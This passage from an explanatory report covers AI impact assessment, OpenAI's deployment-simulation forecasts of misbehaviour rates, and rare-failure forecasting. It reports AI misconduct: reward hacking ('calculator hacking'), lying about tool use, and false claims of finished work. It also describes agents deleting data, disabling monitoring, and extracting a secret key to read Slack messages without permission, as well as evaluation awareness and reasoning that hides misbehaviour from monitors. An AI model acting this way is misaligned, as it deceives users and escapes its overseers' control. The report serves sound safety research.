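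All these methods are harder to apply to general-purpose models than to the systems they were designed for. Fishbone analysis also works poorly for causes that reinforce each other, such as competition between developers. Ready-made lists of AI risks can reveal blind spots, but they can also lead a team to think its own list is complete. *Open Problems* finds that many leading developers' safety frameworks focus on what a model can do and cover where and how people will use it less systematically. It also finds that most organisations do not go through possible misuses systematically.

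### Asking experts and the public

People who know a setting can often name effects that the developer would not think of, even if they know nothing about language models. A pharmacist knows that some children's medicines come in two strengths and that parents mix them up. A clinic receptionist can guess how a product will affect phone calls on Monday morning.

NIST recommends consulting end users and communities that a system might affect, and recording what they say about both good and bad effects. The ISO/IEC draft suggests involving labour representatives, who might see a benefit to the employer as a harm to its staff. In its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide*, Microsoft tells teams to work together on the intended uses, the list of people affected, fairness and possible harms. Its guidance on harms modelling covers how a technology could help or hurt people who are not customers.

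Consultation takes time, and what a developer learns depends on whom it chooses to ask. A health company that consults only doctors may hear a lot about wrong doses but little about what it is like to depend on an app when the nearest clinic is two hours away.

### Tools in which a language model suggests harms

A language model can produce a first list of harms in seconds. *RiskLens* (2026) reviews several such tools. One of them, AHA!, takes a description of how people will use an AI system and generates examples of how the system could harm each affected group, including through its failures. For the health assistant, it might describe what happens to a parent, a child or a pharmacist when the assistant gives a wrong dose. ExploreGen suggests possible uses of a technology and sorts them by the risk categories of the EU's AI Act. BLIP collects undesirable consequences of digital technologies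 from online articles.

Language models often make vague suggestions, so tool builders write detailed instructions to prevent them. The tool in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) instructs its model to propose one risk at a time, in under ten words. The example of a good answer is that a system marks down CVs with non-English names, while the bad example is only that it creates bias.

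Farsight is for people who are still experimenting with an AI product. When they write instructions for a model, Farsight finds news of past incidents that resemble their project. It also generates an editable tree of possible uses, the people each use could affect, and the harms those people could suffer.

*Farsight* (2024) reports an experiment with 42 people recruited through Google, most of whom had little experience of assessing harms. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing the possible harms of an email summariser without help. They then considered the harms of a program that detects abusive text. For this task, 14 people used Farsight, 14 used a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and 14 used a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a published list of 20 kinds of harm. Finally, all participants listed the possible harms of an article summariser,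 again without help.

| Aid | Average change in harms listed without help |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

Most participants began looking for harms by asking how the software could fail. After using any of the three aids, more of them asked who would use it and for what. Farsight had the largest effect on whether they considered people who do not use the product and harms that lead to other harms.

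In a second comparison, 28 of the participants tried both the guide and one of the Farsight tools. They listed about four more harms with the tools than with the guide. The lists made with the tools included harms that the language model generated and participants chose to keep, so part of the difference came from the model.

The experiment found no significant difference in how likely or severe the harms were. Seven researchers rated the 989 harms, with three ratings for each, but they hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With ratings this noisy, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. If experienced researchers cannot agree on whether a harm is likely, one team's likelihood rating in an impact assessment is weak evidence unless data supports it.

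Some participants disagreed about what counts as a harm. For example, the tools suggested that pupils without a maths tutoring app might feel left behind. Some thought this was important, while others objected to counting harms to people who do not use the product.

### Comparing anticipated harms with recorded incidents

A better test of a list is whether it includes the harms that later happen. No study in this area has tested a large set of impact assessments this way, and companies seldom publish them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) instead tested the filings in which companies that sell shares in the United States must tell investors about their important risks. They collected 18,229 filings from 328 companies, along with 9,001 incidents in which AI caused harm. They used language models to sort both into 24 types of risk, and a human coder who checked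 a sample largely agreed with the results.

For 1,901 incidents, company filings were available from before and after the event. The company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand in 45% of cases. In half of all cases, it disclosed the risk neither beforehand nor in its next filing.

Companies had warned of 62% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type involved when changes to Google's search cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

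A company could score well just by listing many risks, so Allmendinger and colleagues estimated the score expected by chance by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year. By chance, filings would have covered 54% of the system failures and 29% of the harms to society. Companies did only a little better than chance on system failures and far worse than chance on harms to society.

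Risk disclosure has improved since ChatGPT appeared. The share of incidents whose risk type a company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Among incidents since the start of 2024 that involved harms to society, the share was still 96%.

These figures probably understate what companies foresaw. Companies have to disclose only what matters to investors, so they may have left out harms that their staff discussed but thought unlikely to cost the company money. But the matching was generous, because a general warning about inaccurate chatbots counted as a warning of any particular inaccurate answer. The incidents come mostly from news reports, which over-represent large companies and English-speaking countries.

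Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a study in which Rao and colleagues compared incidents with model cards, the short documents that developers publish about their models. Rao's team found that developers and researchers paid little attention to fraud and manipulation. Incident records can therefore help a team find gaps in its list of possible harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns against relying on these records alone, because many depend on voluntary reports and none can contain a harm that has not happened yet.

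### Where the law requires an assessment

Some laws require an assessment before release or first use. Most of them cover only harms.

| Rule | Who assesses | When | Do benefits count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, fundamental rights assessment | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI | Before first use | No |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models, if they sign | Before release | Not required |
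| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines | Every year, and before launching especially risky functions | Only indirectly |
| UK Online Safety Act | Search engines and services where users share content | Before any significant change | Only indirectly |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most advanced models | By release | No |
| US rules for federal agencies | Agencies that use high-impact AI | Before use | Yes |
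| US testing framework of August 2026 | Developers that volunteer | Before release | No |

Under the AI Act, the organisation that uses a system must carry out the fundamental rights assessment. A bank that buys software to judge loan applicants, for example, must describe how and how often it will use the software, whom the software could affect and how it could harm them, who will supervise it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong. The requirement was originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

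Developers that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice agree to assess four severe risks for each of their most capable models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and large-scale manipulation. They also look for other risks of similar scale and explain to the EU's AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the code concentrates on serious incidents and neglects the combined effect of many small biases. For example, if a model slightly underrates women in millions of job applications, no single case would count as a serious incident.

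The Digital Services Act and the Online Safety Act regulate online services, whether or not they use AI. The laws address benefits indirectly, by requiring companies to consider freedom of expression when they choose safety measures. A platform could argue that a strict filter would block legitimate pictures, but neither law requires it to estimate how much good a new feature will do.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The health company's poisonings would fall far below that threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management,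 but requires them to disclose the evidence behind it and allows government bodies to check their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

A White House memorandum of April 2025, M-25-21, requires United States federal agencies to assess the possible harms and benefits of "high-impact" AI before they use it. They must state its purpose and expected benefit, supported by figures or a reasoned explanation, describe its effects on privacy and civil rights, and get an independent review.

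The newest American scheme for developers is narrower. According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), it tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks, and developers can decline to take part. President Trump ordered the scheme on 2 June, and the White House had completed it by early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies.

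Legislators may leave benefits out of legal requirements because companies already have a commercial reason to look for them. But a company can then meet its legal duties without comparing harms and benefits, and any comparison depends on its own policies.

### The case of Grok's image editing

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X let users use Grok to edit pictures posted on the site. Within days, people were using it to undress women in photographs, and some of the sexualised images showed children.

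This misuse was foreseeable because an app called DeepNude had done the same to photographs of women in 2019. The misuse harmed the people in the pictures, many of whom had never used Grok, so a team that thought only about its users could have missed them. A team using Microsoft's template would have had to list them as people affected and describe how misuse could hurt them.

Regulators asked whether X had assessed the feature before launch. On 12 January 2026 the UK's regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act, partly to determine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making a significant change to its service. Two weeks later the European Commission opened a case under the Digital Services Act. It is examining whether X should have sent it a special risk assessment before launching Grok functions with a critical impact on the platform's risks. In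 February Ireland's data protection authority began an inquiry that covers whether X had carried out the assessment that EU privacy law requires before high-risk uses of personal data.

X first responded by limiting image editing through Grok's account on the platform to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said it had stopped the account from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, and that it had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. X did not mention a risk assessment in the statement.

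None of the three regulators had ruled by the end of February 2026. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Ofcom can fine a service up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and that the Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of worldwide revenue.

The British case also exposed a gap in the law. Ofcom said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app because of the way the Online Safety Act applies to chatbots. The duty to assess the risk beforehand depended on which product the user opened, even though the same model could make the same picture in either one.

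## Can a developer predict how often a new model will misbehave?

OpenAI's deployment simulation estimates how common each kind of misbehaviour will be in a new model by replaying real conversations through the model before release and counting the failures. In tests on OpenAI's own models, it usually predicted correctly whether a misbehaviour would become much more or much less common. For GPT-5.4, though, its predicted rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same.

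### How deployment simulation works

The method assumes that people will ask a new chatbot roughly what they asked the old one. Williams and colleagues divide it into five steps:

1. The team picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
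4. The team fixes the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and counts how many replies have it. That share is the forecast.
5. After release, the team applies the same grading instructions to the new model's real conversations and compares the results.

Suppose the health company wants to put a newer model in its assistant. It takes a random sample of 200,000 recent messages, has the new model answer each one, and finds 40 dangerous answers about doses. It therefore forecasts 20 per 100,000 messages. Because the sample is random, the most common uses get the most tests, as they would with an operational profile.

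Each simulated conversation contains only one new reply, and no user responds to it, as in a shadow run. If the new model tends to go wrong gradually over 20 messages, the simulation may miss it, because the old model wrote all the earlier replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

### The test on GPT-5 models

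Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. Each forecast needs conversations with an earlier model, so they could make forecasts for only three of the four.

The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. Most of the other nine were forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 graded the replies, and for this second group it also read the model's written reasoning.

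The team compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. These were available for nine kinds of disallowed content. The other method assumed that the new model would misbehave at the same rate as the last one.

Williams and colleagues found that simulation was much better than difficult prompts at predicting large changes in misbehaviour rates. Among misbehaviours whose real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for difficult prompts. When they included the kinds of misbehaviour that have no difficult prompts, simulation was correct for 84% of the large changes.

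Difficult test prompts can give a misleading forecast of how often a model will misbehave in real use. GPT-5.1 helped with violent crime less often than GPT-5 in real use, with the rate falling from 35.2 to 19.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The simulation had predicted a fall of about the same proportion. Difficult prompts about violent crime had suggested a rise, since GPT-5.1 failed 4.1% of them and GPT-5 failed 1.8%. The results can differ in this way because most real requests are ordinary, and a model can improve on those while getting worse at the hardest ones.

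The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to how the team scored ties. Three of the six wrong predictions from difficult prompts were about extremism. Every model passed every extremism test, so the prompts predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and difficult prompts in 7. When small changes were included as well as large ones, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and difficult prompts in 16.

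Simulation also predicts how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of this size means a forecast of either 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

### Comparison with assuming no change

The simulation requires hundreds of thousands of new replies, which a developer can avoid by assuming the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues found that the simulation's forecasts were more accurate than GPT-5.2's rates for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and had no overall advantage. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies.

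| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
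| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's median error of 1.5 times is less impressive given that using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 also gives a median error of about 1.5 times. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates on a logarithmic scale across all three releases. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates. Both correlations are high because some misbehaviours are over 100 times as common as others, and any forecast that gets this broad pattern right will correlate well.

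To compare the methods overall, the team measured how improbable each forecast made the real count. If the forecast rate is p, and graders find K cases in N replies, the score is:

score = −[K × ln(p) + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)]

Lower scores are better. Per 100,000 replies, the simulation did 97 points better than "no change" on lying about tools, but 100 points worse on fabricated facts and 57 points worse on calculator hacking. Rare misbehaviours hardly affect the total. For example, the simulation's forecast for extremism was closer to the actual rate than GPT-5.2's rate was, but this improved its score by only about one point. The overall result therefore depends on a few categories, and a test with only 20 categories could miss a modest real advantage.

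The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change for 8 of the 11 misbehaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9. OpenAI reasonably argues that large changes matter most in a release decision. But a forecast of no change is bound to do well when rates change little, and a developer does not know beforehand which rates will change much.

The forecasts also underestimated the rate of disallowed content in 8 of 11 categories. For example, the forecast for encouraging emotional reliance was only a third of the real rate.

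### Calculator hacking and the sources of error

In calculator hacking, which appeared in GPT-5.1, the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI classifies this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers intended.

This was the simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the simulation predicted a sharp drop when the rate in fact roughly tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

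A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, the team ran GPT-5.4 again, this time on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. This gives three rates:

- A is the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replaying GPT-5.2's conversations.
- B is the rate from GPT-5.4 replaying its own conversations.
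- C is GPT-5.4's real rate.

The total error is then the product of two ratios:

A / C = (A / B) × (B / C)

A and B share a model and a simulator, so any difference between them comes from the conversations. B and C share a model and the same kind of conversations, so any difference between them comes from the simulator. If A is 10, B is 20 and C is 60, the forecast is six times too low, with a factor of two from the change in conversations and a factor of three from the simulator. The two errors can also cancel, so a forecast can look accurate even when both are large.

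The simulator caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect simulator, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main cause was generating replies with different software than ChatGPT uses, a mismatch the team has since corrected. The mismatch could easily affect calculator hacking, which depends on how the browser tool works.

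The team could calculate B only after people had used GPT-5.4. Before a release, a developer can run the same check on the previous model by replaying that model's conversations and comparing the result with its known rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that this check on GPT-5.5 gave a median error of a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. The check shows how good the simulator is, but it doesn't show how users will change.

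Users changed even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next. Users did not cause all of this variation, because OpenAI also adjusted its models' instructions during these periods. The team now thinks it should have sampled only the most recent conversations. It also warns that the method may not work as well when a model gains a major new ability, because old conversations cannot contain requests that only the new model could handle.

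### Finding misbehaviour nobody has listed

A new kind of misbehaviour has no grading instructions, so the third step, the automated audit, has to find it. Williams and colleagues ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have found calculator hacking before release. They describe this as limited evidence that the audit works, because they already knew about calculator hacking and it was fairly common.

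The prediction for GPT-5.4 was that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies. This threshold is based on the assumption that the audit catches any misbehaviour that appears at least 10 times in a sample of 700,000 replies. A misbehaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 should appear 20 times on average in that sample, and the chance that it appears fewer than 10 times is about 0.5%. Even with ten such misbehaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%.

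The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new, as predicted. However, the calculation assumes that the auditor always notices something that occurs 10 times, and calculator hacking is the only case that supports this assumption.

### When OpenAI made the predictions

OpenAI published early forecasts for GPT-5.4 when it released the model. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the company's harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 replies. The research team had also registered a full set of predictions in early March 2026, before the release.

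The main results use newer forecasts. After the release, the team made its simulator more realistic and registered these forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. Williams and colleagues call the forecasts "outcome-blinded" and say they did not produce them entirely before release. OpenAI simply called them "pre-registered" in its post about the research.

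The team had not seen the results when it made the April forecasts, so it could not have adjusted them to fit. But executives deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 could have used only the March forecasts, which did worse. Williams and colleagues publish the results for every version. The p-values below are the chance of seeing an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the simulation were no better, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

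| Version of the forecasts | Against "no change" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, after release but before seeing results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues later found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. One was a programming error that weakened the forecasts from difficult prompts. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look like a bad forecast. With both corrected, the simulation still does better than difficult prompts, but the researchers say nobody should treat this as confirmed, because they made the corrections after seeing the results.

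OpenAI has continued to use the method. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that poor responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. It compared simulations of the new and old models. If the simulator always gave rates a third too low, for example, the predicted percentage change would be the same. OpenAI decided that the rise in sexual content did not materially change the model's overall risk.

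The evidence for such changes can be weak. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large no more than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories. At that threshold, 20 comparisons could produce about two false alarms even if nothing had changed.

OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulator so much that the predicted and real rates were no longer comparable. It is sensible for a developer to improve its forecasting method between releases, but it also has to keep the old version running to check its forecasts.

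### Whether models notice the simulation

Replaying real conversations should also reduce evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues checked this in three ways with GPT-5.2, comparing real conversations, simulated ones and ordinary tests.

Researchers gave complete conversations to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each conversation was a test. The copies identified 98.9% to 100% of ordinary tests, often from obvious clues such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called "solution.py". They also mistook 5.4% of real conversations for tests, mostly ones in which users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. They labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests.

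This shows what a model can detect when asked, but not whether its reasoning mentions tests unprompted. To measure that, a monitoring program searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. It found them in 1.2% to 26.8% of replies in alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of replies in real use. Another monitor found "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, in 62% to 76% of replies in alignment tests and 0.12% of replies in real use. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

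These results are evidence for the simulation's main advantage over ordinary tests, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. A candidate model has to continue conversations that an older model began, and might detect that the earlier replies do not sound like its own.

### Simulating agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending messages. Its next step depends on what the tools return, so a developer cannot replay its work from the text alone. An unreleased model with access to live systems might cause the damage the developer is trying to predict. The developer often cannot rebuild every file, server and network connection as it was during the original work.

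Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could read the original conversation, run commands in a copy of the code as it was at the time, search a database of past tool responses, and read from network services without changing them.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A more capable judge might detect differences that GPT-5.4 missed. In later tests, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, simulated work by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra passed as real about 42% of the time.

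One forecast about agents has been roughly checked against actual use. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. Such actions include deleting cloud data without asking and disabling a monitoring system. When OpenAI's staff began using the model, monitoring showed an increase similar in size to the one predicted.

The simulation predicted that the next model, GPT-6 Astra, would seriously misbehave less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 internal Codex tasks with both models. Monitors flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's, a fall of 53%. In one of the 34, an employee asked Astra to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Without asking for permission, Astra extracted the service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages.

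One reason to be cautious about the 53% is that Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed signs of awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, but this excluded only tasks in which a model stated its suspicion.

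The monitors also detect misbehaviour mainly by reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than the reasoning of earlier models. The number of flags could therefore have fallen partly because the monitors missed more misbehaviour. The same problem affects forecasts for chatbots, since graders also read the reasoning to detect most kinds of deception. Checking the forecast after release would not reveal the error, because the same graders would miss the same kinds of cases both times.

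### Whether outsiders can do the same

Only OpenAI can sample ChatGPT's private conversations, so outside researchers need another source. WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

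Forecasts based on WildChat conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. Outsiders usually cannot see a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the graders raised the average error for deception and similar misbehaviour from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference small enough to be chance.

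Some errors were much larger than these averages. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider who predicts 10 cases per 100,000 this way should therefore allow for anything from about 1 to 110. Errors were much larger for misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks, such as false claims to have finished work. WildChat contains few conversations involving either. In about two-thirds of the sampled conversations, the user wrote no more than two messages.

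Companies cannot share their users' conversations with each other, but a public collection such as WildChat allows comparisons between their models. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 flag replies as misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in a ranking made with Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The WildChat and Petri rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

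This agreement is surprising, because everyday chats rarely give a model the chance to misbehave as seriously as Petri's scenarios do. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that also governs severe misbehaviour. Or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, in which case neither ranking is much evidence about severe misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that a judge made by OpenAI might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI judge hardly changed the order, but the second judge could share that bias.

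### What the rates leave out

Williams and colleagues tested OpenAI's ChatGPT forecasts on only part of its business, leaving out business accounts, conversations with attached files, temporary chats, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own products. If the health company builds its assistant on GPT-5.4 through the API, OpenAI's forecasts may not apply to the assistant, and the company would have to replay its own users' conversations. OpenAI also doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

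The forecasts in the GPT-5.4 system card also describe the model without the product's other safeguards. OpenAI expected fewer violations in practice, because separate filters block some of the model's violating replies.

The rates also depend on the graders. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported a lower score for avoiding hateful content on its difficult prompts. It traced this to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. If a grader makes the same mistake before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate even though both are wrong.

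Even an accurate misbehaviour rate does not measure harm to people. GPT-5.4 asked for needless confirmation in 17.6 of every 100,000 replies and produced disallowed sexual content involving minors in 12.3. Needless confirmation wastes a few seconds, while sexual content involving minors is among the most serious of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. An average over all 20 would give both the same weight.

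The rates also count replies, not people. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, or 321 in a million. Those 321 replies could have gone to 321 different people, or to three people who each received more than a hundred. The rate is the same either way, but the three people are much more likely to come to harm. OpenAI would have to follow individual users over time to distinguish these cases, and its method can't do that because it regenerates only one reply per conversation.

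## How are failures too rare to appear in tests predicted?

Suppose the health company's assistant recommends a fatal dose once in 10 million conversations. A test of a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing such an answer:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

If a product gives a fatal answer in one of every 10 million conversations, a billion real conversations would contain about 100. By the rule of three, the company would need 30 million test conversations without a fatal answer to show that the rate is at most one in 10 million. Replaying past conversations would not help much. Williams and colleagues use a one-in-10-million failure as an example of what their simulation misses.

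Developers can measure how close a model comes to failing and extrapolate, or make failures more common in the test and correct for that afterwards.

### Measuring near misses

A chatbot that refuses a request once may grant it on the thousandth attempt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely next word, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it chose words with some randomness, as chatbots usually do, and answered each request 10,000 times, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful reply.

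*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly by Anthropic researchers, bases its forecasts on each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the share of replies that would show the behaviour if someone sent the same prompt repeatedly. A prompt that fails once in a thousand tries and one that fails once in a billion will usually both pass an ordinary test, but their elicitation probabilities show that the first is much closer to failing.

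Two measures of risk follow from it. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. Aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of the n prompts produces the behaviour when people send each of them once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can be very different. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001%, but the aggregate risk is 63%. Worst-query risk matters more when an attacker can find the most effective prompt and keep sending it.

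### Extending a straight line

To forecast the worst prompt among 100,000 from a test of 1,000, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher score means a riskier prompt. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and note what share of prompts score above each one. This share is the survival probability, S(ψ). They fit a straight line to its logarithm:

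log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. Its survival probability is 1/n by definition, and the logarithm of 1/n is −log n, so:

−log n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Inverting the first formula turns the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). Jones and colleagues print the formula for Q(n) with the opposite sign on b, which does not follow from their previous line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula for Q(n) as written above.

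On this line, −log p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the health company finds that one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. Then −log p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. Reducing it by a quarter twice more gives the forecast for one prompt in 100,000.

| One prompt in | −log p | Elicitation probability | Source |
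|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% | Forecast |

With the misprinted sign, the last forecast would be 99% instead of 2%.

Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. It is the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels. For many kinds of random quantity, the highest value in a large sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the survival probability falls in a straight line at high scores. They support this assumption by analogy to how language models improve with more training, but they don't prove it.

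Small errors in the test results grow as the line is extended. If the company had measured 0.05% instead of 0.1% for the one-in-1,000 prompt, its forecast for one in 100,000 would be 0.6% instead of 2%. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how a few extreme values can mislead. In a test with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model seemed to substantially change the shape of its most toxic results. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about 30 times smaller, although the small sample had passed a standard check of fit. Estimating the shape of the tail, as Zhou did, takes more data than fitting a line whose shape is already assumed, but Jones and colleagues use only ten scores. After Zhou rescaled the toxicity scores, their tails were close to the Gumbel pattern, which mildly supports the assumed shape.

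### How accurate the forecasts were

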